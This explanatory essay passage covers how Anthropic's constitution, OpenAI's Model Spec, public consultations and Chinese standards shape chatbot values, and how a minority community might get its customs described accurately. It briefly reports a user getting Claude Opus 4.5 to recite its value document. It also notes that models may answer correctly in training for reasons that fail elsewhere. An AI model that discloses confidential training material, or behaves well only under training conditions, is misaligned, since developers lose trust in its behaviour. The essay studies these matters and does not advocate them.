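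Claude's constitution was already shaping a model on the market before Anthropic published it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025, and how Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was part of the training. The published version has over 35,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what the community has written online, yet it almost certainly shapes Claude's values far more than that writing does.

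More people work on OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of the spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, and OpenAI reports that many changes came from it.

The Spec contains hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and defaults, which users and the businesses that build on the model can change. Those businesses can also set the model's point of view, so a tourist board could probably instruct its visitors' chatbot to promote the festival as a beer garden.

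OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, but not the full training recipe. One technique it mentions is deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the opposite, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Training also can't cover every situation, especially rare ones such as a request for a lesson plan about one minority's festival.

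A model that has learned about the community's funeral rites only from visitors' articles can follow a rule to be truthful and still repeat their mistakes. A more specific rule would help, and it could be a single sentence telling the model to give a people's own account of its customs and mention where outsiders disagree. The rule would apply to every community, including those that supplied no data, but only the company can add it.

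### Asking a thousand people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write the rules for a chatbot. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, they invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and reworded them to suit the training method.

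About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, for instance for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The team then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of stereotypes in all nine categories, which included disability and physical appearance. This is good evidence that changing the rules can change a model's values even when the data stays the same.

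The model with the public's rules was only an experiment. Anthropic did add one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution for Claude 3, a deployed model released in 2024. But the experiment compared two whole constitutions, so it can't show how much effect that one principle had.

OpenAI's 2025 consultations dealt directly with the rules for its products. In February it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on contentious subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

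People agreed with that model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% probably overstates support for the Spec, because the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which may be why it matched people's tastes.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

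In these experiments, neither company measured how a change in rules affected a model that people use. Anthropic measured the effect of the public's rules on a model that it did not release, and OpenAI amended the rules for models in public use without measuring the effect.

A small group may also have no members in the sample. In a random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population, the chance of including any of the community's 50,000 members is about 1 in 160. In a sample of the same size from a country of 50 million, it is about 63%. The 2023 method would serve that member better than OpenAI's survey, because she could propose her own rule about minority customs and other people could vote for it. In the survey she could write comments and scoring criteria, but OpenAI had chosen the requests and was unlikely to have included one about the festival.

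### Who can insist on an accurate description

The table compares the three routes.

| | Who takes part | Whom the result binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standards and rules | Officials, companies and universities draft; the public can comment on drafts | Developers that offer services to the public in China | The state |
| Developers' written rules | Staff and invited experts; the public can send feedback | Nobody outside the company, which binds itself | The company, at any time |
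| Public consultation | About 1,000 people whom the company recruits | Nobody | The company, even after adopting a proposal |

Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft GB/T 45654, but no organisation for minority languages did. The public had two months in 2024 to comment on GB/T 45652, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. That is much longer than the registry's five working days, but the deadline passed before most people had any reason to know what the standard would do.

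Consumer law puts some pressure on developers to keep their promises. OpenAI, for example, has publicly committed never to use its standing instructions to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. A regulator could treat a broken commitment as misleading, much as the FTC did with Everalbum's statements about photos. A company can avoid this by changing the commitment before breaking it. When Anthropic replaced its list of principles in 2026, it didn't need the agreement of the people who had inspired one of them. A signed licence covers much less, but the community could go to court to enforce it.

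The community could use these routes to ask for an accurate description of its customs. Anyone can complain or send feedback, including the elder and the teenager. Among the data rights, only a trust or a community association gives both of them a way to ask. But they complain as individuals, and a complaint from the whole community has no special standing.

China's standards cover both pretraining and post-training, and developers' written rules cover the parts of post-training that data rights don't. The community can comment, but it gets no right to refuse and no payment. If a developer adopts the community's suggestion, the effect could last longer than that of deleting a recording, because the company can apply the same rule to its next model.

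A new rule could improve the tone of the description, but it would not supply the date of the festival. The association would therefore do best to send each developer a short set of questions with correct answers. In China, GB/T 45654 requires companies to accept complaints from the public and set a time limit for handling them, so a company would have to deal with the questions by its own deadline, but it would not have to agree with the answers.
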